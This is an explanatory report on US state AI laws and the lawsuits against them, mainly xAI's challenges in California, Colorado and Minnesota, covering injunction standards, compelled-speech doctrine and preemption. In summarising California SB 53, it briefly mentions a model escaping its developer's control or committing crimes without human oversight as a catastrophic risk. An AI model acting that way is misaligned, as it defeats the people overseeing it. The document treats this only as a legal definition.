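# How AI developers fight state AI laws, and what this means for safety regulation

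## State AI laws and the legal grounds for challenging them

In the United States, most binding rules on artificial intelligence are state laws. Congress has passed narrow statutes, such as the Take It Down Act against sexual images published without the subject's consent, but no comprehensive AI law. State legislatures have written rules for chatbots, hiring software, deepfakes and the most capable AI models. AI developers, trade associations and the federal government have fought several of these rules in court, in Congress and in the legislatures that wrote them. The court cases rely on constitutional doctrines, most of which are decades older than the technology.

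### Why the states regulate AI

A state can regulate AI under its general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. Unlike Congress, it does not need a specific power listed in the Constitution. A state AI law is invalid if the Constitution prohibits it or a federal law displaces it. Congress could pass such a federal law but has not. In August 2025, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues saw little prospect of Congress moving a substantive AI bill and described the states as filling the void (*What's Next for State AI Regulation*). That forecast has held through December 2026.

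In *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird sorted most state AI laws into six areas: automated decisions about people, companion chatbots, prices based on personal data, frontier models, nonconsensual deepfakes, and AI in licensed professions such as medicine. By mid-2026, eight states had enacted laws on companion chatbots, with start dates from November 2025 to July 2027.

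The Trump administration wants fewer such laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to work toward a national AI policy framework, set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state laws in court, and withhold funding from states that regulate AI. The order makes exceptions for state laws on children's safety, data center construction and government purchasing. The White House later asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws, as the law firm White & Case reported in *AI meets the gavel*. Colorado, Minnesota and Illinois nevertheless enacted AI laws in the months after the order.

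Opponents of state regulation object most to the prospect of fifty different sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws." The objection is stronger for chatbot laws, which differ in whom they cover and who may sue, than for the three state laws on frontier models, which share most of their definitions word for word.

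### The laws in dispute

Those three are the frontier safety laws, which target catastrophic risks from the most capable models. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. The statute, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers," those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a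 safety framework, its plan for assessing and limiting such risks.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then negotiated changes with the legislature. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual audits by an independent third party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

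The other laws in dispute have different aims. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, concerns training data, the material a model learns from. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points, such as who owns the data and whether any of it is under copyright. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), pointed out that the act does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. Colorado's SB 24-205, also from 2024, was the only broad, risk-based AI statute that any state had passed. Colorado repealed it before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower disclosure law. Minnesota's HF 1606 bans "nudification" technology, software that adds realistic intimate body parts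 to a picture of someone. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an entry in a public tracker of lawsuits against state AI laws, describes the law's terms and the litigation over it.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
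| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
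| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that the public in California can use | Post a summary of training data | None in the act itself | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI, for example in hiring, housing and health care | Prevent algorithmic discrimination; assess systems for bias | Never applied | Due June 30, 2026; governor signed the repeal on May 14, 2026 |
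| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses whose automated tools materially influence consequential decisions; developers of those tools | Tell people about the tool and about adverse outcomes; offer human review where commercially reasonable | None can apply before 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Providers of AI nudification technology | Do not offer it | $500,000 per violation | August 1, 2026 |

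As of December 2026, no developer is known to have sued over any of the three frontier safety laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, filed all the developer lawsuits against the other laws in the table. It challenged AB 2013, Colorado's first law and Minnesota's ban. (The company became SpaceXAI in 2026, but court captions still use the old name.)

A likely reason for this pattern is that SB 53 requires something many of the developers it covers already did. The California legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. The size of the fines does not explain the pattern. xAI challenged AB 2013 in court even though that law has no penalty clause, and a $1 million penalty under SB 53 is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million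 threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

Lawsuits against the New York and Illinois laws could also come soon, even though there were none in early December. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. xAI filed its case against AB 2013 late in 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and its Minnesota case five days before that law did.

### How a company challenges a state law

A company that thinks a law is unconstitutional can break it, wait for the state to sue, and raise the Constitution as a defense. Few large companies want to take that risk, so most bring a pre-enforcement suit, which asks a federal court to block the law before the state enforces it against them. The company must show that it intends to do something the law arguably forbids, or to refuse something the law requires, and that there is a credible threat of enforcement.

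The defendant is usually the state's attorney general. States are immune from most suits in federal court, but since *Ex parte Young* (1908) plaintiffs have been able to sue the official who would enforce a law and ask the court to block enforcement. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the AB 2013 case therefore names Rob Bonta "in his official capacity" as attorney general of California.

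Constitutional cases can take years, and the law would apply in the meantime. Plaintiffs therefore ask early on for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case goes on. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises. The judge considers four things:

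1. whether the plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, that is, to win the case in the end;
2. whether the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. whether the balance of equities and hardships favors the plaintiff;
4. whether an injunction is in the public interest.

Free-speech claims have an advantage under this test. The Supreme Court held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable injury, so a company that is likely to win its speech claim usually comes close to meeting the second requirement. A company that faces only compliance costs has a harder time showing such injury. When the opponent is the government, courts merge the third and fourth requirements because they treat the state's interest and the public's as the same.

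Federal courts in California apply a somewhat looser version of the test for an injunction. In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's challenge to the state's climate disclosure laws, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California restated the sliding scale that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allows. A plaintiff that raises only "serious questions going to the merits" can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements.

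Even so, xAI's challenge to AB 2013 failed on the first factor. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction, writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), which falls short of a likelihood. The ruling did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional or end the case. Courts can also deny an injunction because of delay. In Minnesota the court refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law's passage to sue.

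A court win may also protect fewer companies than it once did. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not grant broader relief than the plaintiffs need. If xAI obtained an injunction against a disclosure law, the state could in principle still enforce it against OpenAI or Google.

### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A company also has to choose how broadly to challenge the law. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike the law down for everyone it covers. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that the law is unconstitutional in the company's own circumstances, which would leave the law in force elsewhere. The distinction became much more important after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

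In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large internet platforms could remove, rank or label their users' posts. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, brought facial challenges to both. One appeals court kept most of Florida's law blocked, while another ruled for Texas, reasoning that content moderation is not speech. The Supreme Court threw out both judgments because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. The lawyers had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and hardly anyone had considered direct messaging or other services.

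The Court said that in such cases a judge must first establish what the law covers, then decide which of its applications violate the First Amendment, and then compare those with the rest. The plaintiff wins only if a substantial number of applications are unconstitutional "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep." On the substance, however, the majority said that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against the platforms' main feeds.

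AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the Californian public, from a single programmer to Google, and a developer bringing a facial challenge must account for that whole range. In an as-applied challenge, a developer can argue instead that one required disclosure, such as the names of the companies that license data to it, would cause it a specific injury. It then has to prove the injury, which makes evidence about its own operations valuable. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Judge Bernal faulted xAI for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about AI development. A frontier safety law covers only a handful of companies and a short list of documents, so either kind of challenge would need less guesswork about the law's reach.

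### Three levels of free-speech review

Most developer lawsuits rely at least partly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech. The amendment gives challengers little help against a law that regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. If the law regulates speech, the court chooses how strictly to review it, and that choice often decides the case.

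Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state to pass. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, which normally means no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. Courts apply this test mostly to laws that single out speech for its content. California lost under it in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), after it banned the sale of violent video games to minors and could not show that the games caused the harm it feared.

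Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. It applies to most limits on commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a product or a transaction. The usual form of the test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a challenge to New York's ban on utilities promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, but struck the ban down because it also blocked advertisements for efficient uses of power.

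The third level, the Zauderer test, is the most lenient and applies to certain disclosures that the government requires. The information must be factual and uncontroversial, and the duty to disclose it must not be unduly burdensome. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" arrangements to mention that a losing client might still owe court costs. Before *Moody* reached the Supreme Court, two appeals courts disagreed about what counts as an undue burden. One found it unduly burdensome for platforms to explain millions of moderation decisions a day, while the other found no undue burden because the platforms could scale up a complaint process they already ran.

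So far judges have tended to put AI disclosure laws at the two lower levels. White & Case saw an "emerging judicial consensus" in the AB 2013 ruling and a New York decision that dismissed a challenge to a law on algorithmic pricing notices. That is a strong phrase for two trial-court rulings, and xAI has appealed the AB 2013 ruling to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

### Preemption and the other grounds

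Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, and it takes three forms.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Field preemption applies without an explicit provision, when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. For example, states may not set their own radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants, although they may refuse to approve a plant because of its cost. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Federal law requires the makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name label,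 so a state cannot hold them liable for failing to print a stronger warning.

All three forms of preemption require a federal law on the same subject. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so a developer who argues preemption today has little to rely on. The frontier safety laws also include provisions for a future federal law. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law," and California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. In Illinois, that standard must also include independent audits. The California and New York laws have severability clauses, which keep the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down.

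Challengers have other constitutional arguments. In its case against AB 2013, xAI claims that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. A company can also argue that a law is too vague for anyone to know what it requires, or that it violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it. The Justice Department made an equal-protection argument in the Colorado case (LexisNexis, 2026).

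### Who brings and defends the cases

AI developers have responded differently to state AI laws. xAI has gone to court, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of that bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. According to the analysis, some groups might not have updated their positions after recent amendments, so the list is a better guide to their initial positions than to their final ones.

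Trade associations can sue on behalf of their members, so no single company has to put its name on an unpopular case. NetChoice specializes in such suits against state internet laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents a much wider range of businesses, and its suit over climate disclosure raises compelled-speech questions that also matter to AI developers.

The Justice Department challenges state AI laws through the AI Litigation Task Force that President Trump's order called for. It can sue a state itself or join someone else's case. It joined a case in Colorado, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted as the task force's first win.

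State attorneys general defend the laws and usually enforce them too. They have experience with this kind of litigation. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), denied requests from Meta and TikTok in separate cases against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws create no right for private parties to sue, so an injunction against one official would remove most of the legal risk to a developer. In New York and Illinois, a state agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, so a careful plaintiff would name the head of that agency too. The chatbot laws of Washington and Oregon are harder to block because they let injured consumers sue, and an order against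 the attorney general would not bind those consumers.

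## Suing before a law takes effect in Colorado and Minnesota

A company can get much of what it wants from a pre-enforcement suit without winning it. In April 2026 xAI sued to block SB 24-205, Colorado's broad law against AI discrimination. Eighteen days later, at the state's own request, a court ordered the state not to enforce the law. Five weeks after xAI sued, the governor signed the law's repeal. No judge ruled on any of xAI's claims. In July the company sued Minnesota over its ban on nudification tools. Minnesota fought the case, and xAI lost twice in the trial court before an appeals court put the ban on hold in October.

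### Colorado's doubts about its own law

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change SB 24-205 almost since it passed. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) collects their public letters and remarks. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with "reservations" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. The next month Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced they wanted to "revise the new law." In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027.

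That August, Weiser called the bill "really problematic," and Polis called a special session partly to fix it. Legislators agreed only to move the start date to June 30, 2026. xAI had an incentive to pick the most damaging quotations, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* also reported that the governor and the attorney general both had reservations.

### The complaint and the federal intervention

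xAI filed its complaint on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the new start date. The law's central duty was reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in high-stakes decisions. xAI said the law covered Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, because customers could use it to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. Each violation could cost $20,000.

The company made six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public case record, *xAI v. Weiser*. Its lead argument was that Colorado would compel its speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers. It also objected that the law's key terms were vague and that it regulated activity outside Colorado.

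The equal-protection claim allowed the federal government to join the case. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that Colorado was banning one kind of discrimination and approving another. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case if the U.S. attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The Justice Department invoked that right on April 24. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) called the intervention the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order.

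The department attacked both the duty to prevent discrimination and the exemption. The duty covered disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, even if unintended. The department reasoned that a company can avoid liability for such results only if it tracks them by race and sex and adjusts its system until the gaps close. Colorado would therefore be pressing companies to consider race and sex, which the Equal Protection Clause allows a government to do only in narrow circumstances. The department also argued that the exemption made identical conduct lawful or unlawful depending on which group benefited. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reported that the department relied on two Supreme Court precedents, including the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. Under those cases, a government that wants to remedy past discrimination needs evidence of specific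 discriminatory acts. The department said Colorado had no such evidence about an industry as young as AI.

The argument against the exemption looks stronger than the argument against the duty. Federal employment law has made employers liable for unjustified disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), so accepting the department's reasoning would cast doubt on rules far older than SB 24-205. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Weiser could have argued that the state was asking companies to look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited, but he never had to.

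### An agreement instead of a ruling

On the day of the intervention, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case. Their motion contained a non-enforcement agreement, in which a state promises the court not to enforce a law for a time, without any ruling on the law. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the parties' explanation that, because of efforts to amend the law, Weiser did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce anything until the rules were finished.

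Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The same applies to violations of any law the legislature passed in the same session to replace or amend SB 24-205. xAI must file its request, with an amended complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules under the old law or its successor. All other deadlines in the case are on hold until the court rules on that request.

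These terms gave xAI about as much as an injunction would have, and more in one respect, because the order permanently bars Weiser from penalizing violations that occur during the waiting period, even if he later wins a ruling. The order's wording also does not limit this protection to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the law as a whole would go unenforced, while Jenner & Block described a promise not to enforce it against xAI. If the broader reading is right, xAI also obtained relief for its competitors, which a court would have had trouble imposing over a state's objection after *Trump v. CASA*.

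xAI did not have to show that it was likely to win, or meet any other part of the test for an injunction. Judge Chung considered only whether a pause was fair and efficient. He found that it would save the parties the cost of litigation, served the public interest and "does not negatively impact nonparties." Nobody in the case spoke for the job applicants, borrowers and tenants whom the legislature had meant to protect. Those people could not enforce the law themselves either, because SB 24-205 gave that power to the attorney general alone.

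Under the agreement, Weiser gave up little that he had planned to use, because he had no rules in place and the legislature was still considering changes. He also avoided the risk of an adverse precedent and of paying xAI's legal fees, which the company was seeking. xAI gave up the chance of an early ruling that it could cite against other states.

### What Colorado repealed and what it kept

SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, replaced the duty of reasonable care with disclosure duties, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026).

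| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Tools that process personal data and materially influence a consequential decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | No separate duty of care; other antidiscrimination laws still apply |
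| Developers' disclosures | To business customers and the public: how they assess and reduce discrimination risks. To the attorney general: known or likely discrimination | To business customers: intended uses, known limits, categories of training data, instructions |
| Duties of businesses that use the tools | Risk-management program and impact assessments | Record-keeping |
| Rights of people affected | Notice; after an adverse decision, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Notice; after an adverse outcome, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
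| Enforcement | Attorney general only; $20,000 per violation | Attorney general only; until 2030, 60 days to fix a violation unless it is knowing or repeated |

Developers gained the most from the rewrite, which removed their duty of care. xAI had based its claim that Colorado was dictating Grok's answers on that duty, which was also the Justice Department's main target. Developers now mostly have to give their business customers documentation. If xAI challenges the new law, it will have to rewrite much of its complaint around disclosure duties, which courts often review more leniently.

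People who lose a job or a loan because of an automated tool keep most of their rights under the new law, which is still broad in some respects. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares it with California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which also start on January 1, 2027. Colorado's law has no size threshold, applies to nonprofits, and covers tools that only guide or assist a human decision, whereas California's rules cover tools that substantially replace one.

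### Where the Colorado case stands

The agreement also applies to SB 26-189, since the legislature passed it in the same session. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Weiser will not be able to enforce it that day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules a first draft of the rules for August 11, a public hearing for October 26 and final rules before the new year. xAI's 28 days begin only when Weiser adopts the final rules.

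If he does so on December 31, the company will have until January 28 to file. If the court then took as long as the court in xAI's California case did, the new law would go unenforced into the spring of 2027. The order also sets no end date if xAI never files, so Weiser might have to ask the court to lift it.

Between April and mid-November, the only activity on the docket was one lawyer's withdrawal. The case remains open and neither side has won.

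Other businesses have sought a more general delay. Weiser's office told them in October that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. xAI's agreement, by contrast, is binding because a court order backs it.

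### What the lawsuit added

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that xAI's lawsuit led to the repeal. When xAI sued, the 2026 session had about a month left and no legislator had introduced a bill to amend SB 24-205. A year earlier, the governor, the attorney general and the legislature had faced a similar deadline and only delayed the law. This time they replaced all of it within five weeks. Squire Patton Boggs attributed the replacement effort in part to outside pressure.

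Rodriguez, the sponsor, instead presented SB 26-189 as a balanced update, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. The company's article is a weak source, and it also credits litigation and negotiations for the new law. But Rodriguez's description fits the promise to revise the law that he made with Polis and Weiser almost two years before xAI sued. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* also noted that efforts to amend and delay the law were under way when the Justice Department intervened. Baker McKenzie attributed the pause in the case to the possibility that new legislation would overtake it. On that account, the expected rewrite helped produce the non-enforcement agreement, though the agreement may also have influenced the rewrite.

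The agreement may even have made a rewrite less urgent. Once Weiser had promised not to enforce the law, legislators could have adjourned in May and let June 30 pass. They rewrote the law anyway, which suggests they had reasons of their own. But the state could still have lost in federal court, and that risk may have persuaded some defenders of the old law to accept a weaker one.

Colorado would probably have rewritten or delayed SB 24-205 again in 2026 even without xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit may have pushed the state toward repeal, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. It clearly turned Weiser's plan to hold off on enforcement into a binding order, and extended that order to SB 26-189, which did not yet exist. Without the lawsuit, Weiser could have begun enforcing that law on its first day.

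### Minnesota refuses the same deal

Minnesota's HF 1606 had far more support. It passed the state Senate unanimously and drew one opponent in the House, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota. Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. The law sets state penalties of up to $500,000 per violation and lets victims sue for damages.

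xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for a preliminary injunction. In case the judge could not rule in time, it also requested a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can properly consider an injunction. The company would not need the emergency order if Minnesota disclaimed enforcement, as AI Challenge Watch records. Ellison could thus have bought time much as Weiser had. He opposed the motion instead.

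Judge Donovan Frank denied the emergency order on July 31, noting that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before it took effect (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). "Such a delay," he wrote, "suggests that harm is not immediate." In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Ellison asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI lacked standing and that the law was constitutional.

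Despite the federal support, Frank also denied the preliminary injunction on September 4, again mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, so the company could not rely on *Elrod v. Burns* and had to prove its harm separately. But xAI says it already prohibits nude deepfakes of people who have not consented, so it is hard to identify what lawful business it would lose.

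xAI does have an answer to that. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes HF 1606 as a strict-liability law, meaning that a company can be liable without knowing about or intending the violation. A developer with good filters could still owe $500,000 each time a user got around them. xAI has begun suing users whom it accuses of doing exactly that. To be safe, it might have to block lawful images too, which is an injury that courts take seriously in speech cases.

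The company appealed the same day. On October 2 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report. The ban had been in force for two months. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. Appeals courts normally consider the likelihood of success when they grant this kind of relief, so the judges may have taken the speech claim more seriously than the trial court's ruling suggested. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which xAI disputed. The appeal was still pending in early November, and Minnesota has said it will keep defending the law.

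### What made the difference

xAI had the Justice Department on its side in both states, so federal support alone does not explain the different results. The form of the support did differ. In Colorado the United States became a party with its own complaint, and Weiser then faced two opponents. In Minnesota it only filed in support. One reason may be that xAI's case there rests on the First Amendment alone. The Civil Rights Act's automatic right to intervene applies to equal-protection cases.

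The time left before each law took effect mattered, as well as how long xAI waited to sue. xAI sued Colorado nearly 23 months after Polis signed SB 24-205, far longer than the three months that Frank held against it. Colorado's repeated attempts to change the law gave the company an excuse for waiting, and Weiser did not object. xAI also filed almost three months before the Colorado law took effect, which left enough time to negotiate. In Minnesota it left the court five days. A judge may still consider the merits of a late filing, as the judge in xAI's similarly late California case did when he refused its request. A company can avoid the problem by suing soon after the governor signs a law, when a judge has time to hear the case and the state still has time to reconsider.

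Public sympathy helped Minnesota in the trial court, which gave heavy weight to the harm from sexualized images of real people when it balanced the equities. The Eighth Circuit still suspended the ban. Public sympathy also makes Minnesota's legislature unlikely to retreat. Colorado's law protected people too, but from a harm that is harder to see, and the state's governor had doubts about the law.

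The two cases developed differently mainly because the states differed in their willingness to defend their laws. Weiser had called SB 24-205 "really problematic" eight months before xAI sued, and a negotiated pause suited him. Ellison had a nearly unanimous legislature behind him and refused to agree not to enforce the law, so xAI had to argue for an injunction in court. Even if Ellison had agreed, the company would have gained less than in Colorado, because victims could still have sued.

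## xAI's free-speech case against disclosing training data

On December 29, 2025, xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, in a reasoned ruling on xAI's free-speech claims that the later Colorado and Minnesota cases have yet to produce. AB 2013 requires little of developers, but to rule on xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit may have to decide how freely a state can make them publish facts about their models.

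### What AB 2013 asks for

The law covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies generative AI for the public, including state and local agencies. Under the text in AGORA, developers must post documentation on their websites before they offer a system to Californians, free or paid, and again before each substantial modification. The duty applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. It also covers data used for testing and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

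The main item is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. Four concern the data's origin: who supplied or owns it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer collected it, and when the developer first used it. Five concern its content: the number and types of data points, and whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. The other three concern its use: how the data furthers the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned it, and whether the developer used synthetic data (artificial data with some of the statistical characteristics of real data).

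A developer can deal with much of this briefly, since it may give the number of data points in "general ranges" and half of the topics begin with "whether." The law does not expressly require it to publish the data or list individual works. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and systems built for national security or defense and available only to a federal entity.

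The act has no penalty clause of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) therefore expected the attorney general to enforce the act through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices.

### From silence to strict scrutiny

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) made a First Amendment argument alongside its claims about trade secrets and vagueness. The argument starts from the rule that freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent, even about facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past collections had reached charities. The Court reasoned that making people say what they would otherwise leave out changes the content of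 their speech. xAI argued that AB 2013 is a content-based law because requiring a dataset summary changes the content of a developer's speech in the same way.

The company also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, on two grounds. First, the law exempts developers of security, aviation and military models from disclosure, but not developers of, for example, creative-writing models. Second, a state Senate analysis had described the documentation as a way to "identify and mitigate biases." xAI inferred that California wanted to influence Grok's output by making the company disclose what Grok was trained on.

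xAI argued that AB 2013 was subject to strict scrutiny because it regulated speech based on content and viewpoint, and that it would fail both strict and intermediate scrutiny. The company said consumers care how a model performs, which developers already report in model cards, short reports on a model's test results. It argued that a list of datasets would mostly help competitors, and that the law also covers old models that hardly anyone uses.

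xAI's argument that AB 2013 regulates speech by content is stronger than its argument that the law discriminates by viewpoint. Still, every disclosure law dictates a subject, so if that alone triggered strict scrutiny, nutrition labels would face it too. Courts avoid that result by treating commercial speech separately. The viewpoint argument is weak because, as Sokhansanj pointed out, the exemptions for security and defense do not obviously favor any opinion, and AB 2013 does not ask developers to report on bias.

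### Why the judge saw commercial speech

California first argued that xAI had no standing to sue. The company had posted a limited disclosure the day after it filed the case, and evidently wanted to disclose no more. The state would not rule out enforcement. After the hearing in February 2026, Bernal asked the state for a further filing. xAI complained that California still had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). Bernal found the threat of enforcement credible and let the case proceed. A state that promises not to enforce its law gives the company the delay it wants, as in Colorado, but refusing to promise this helps the company establish standing.

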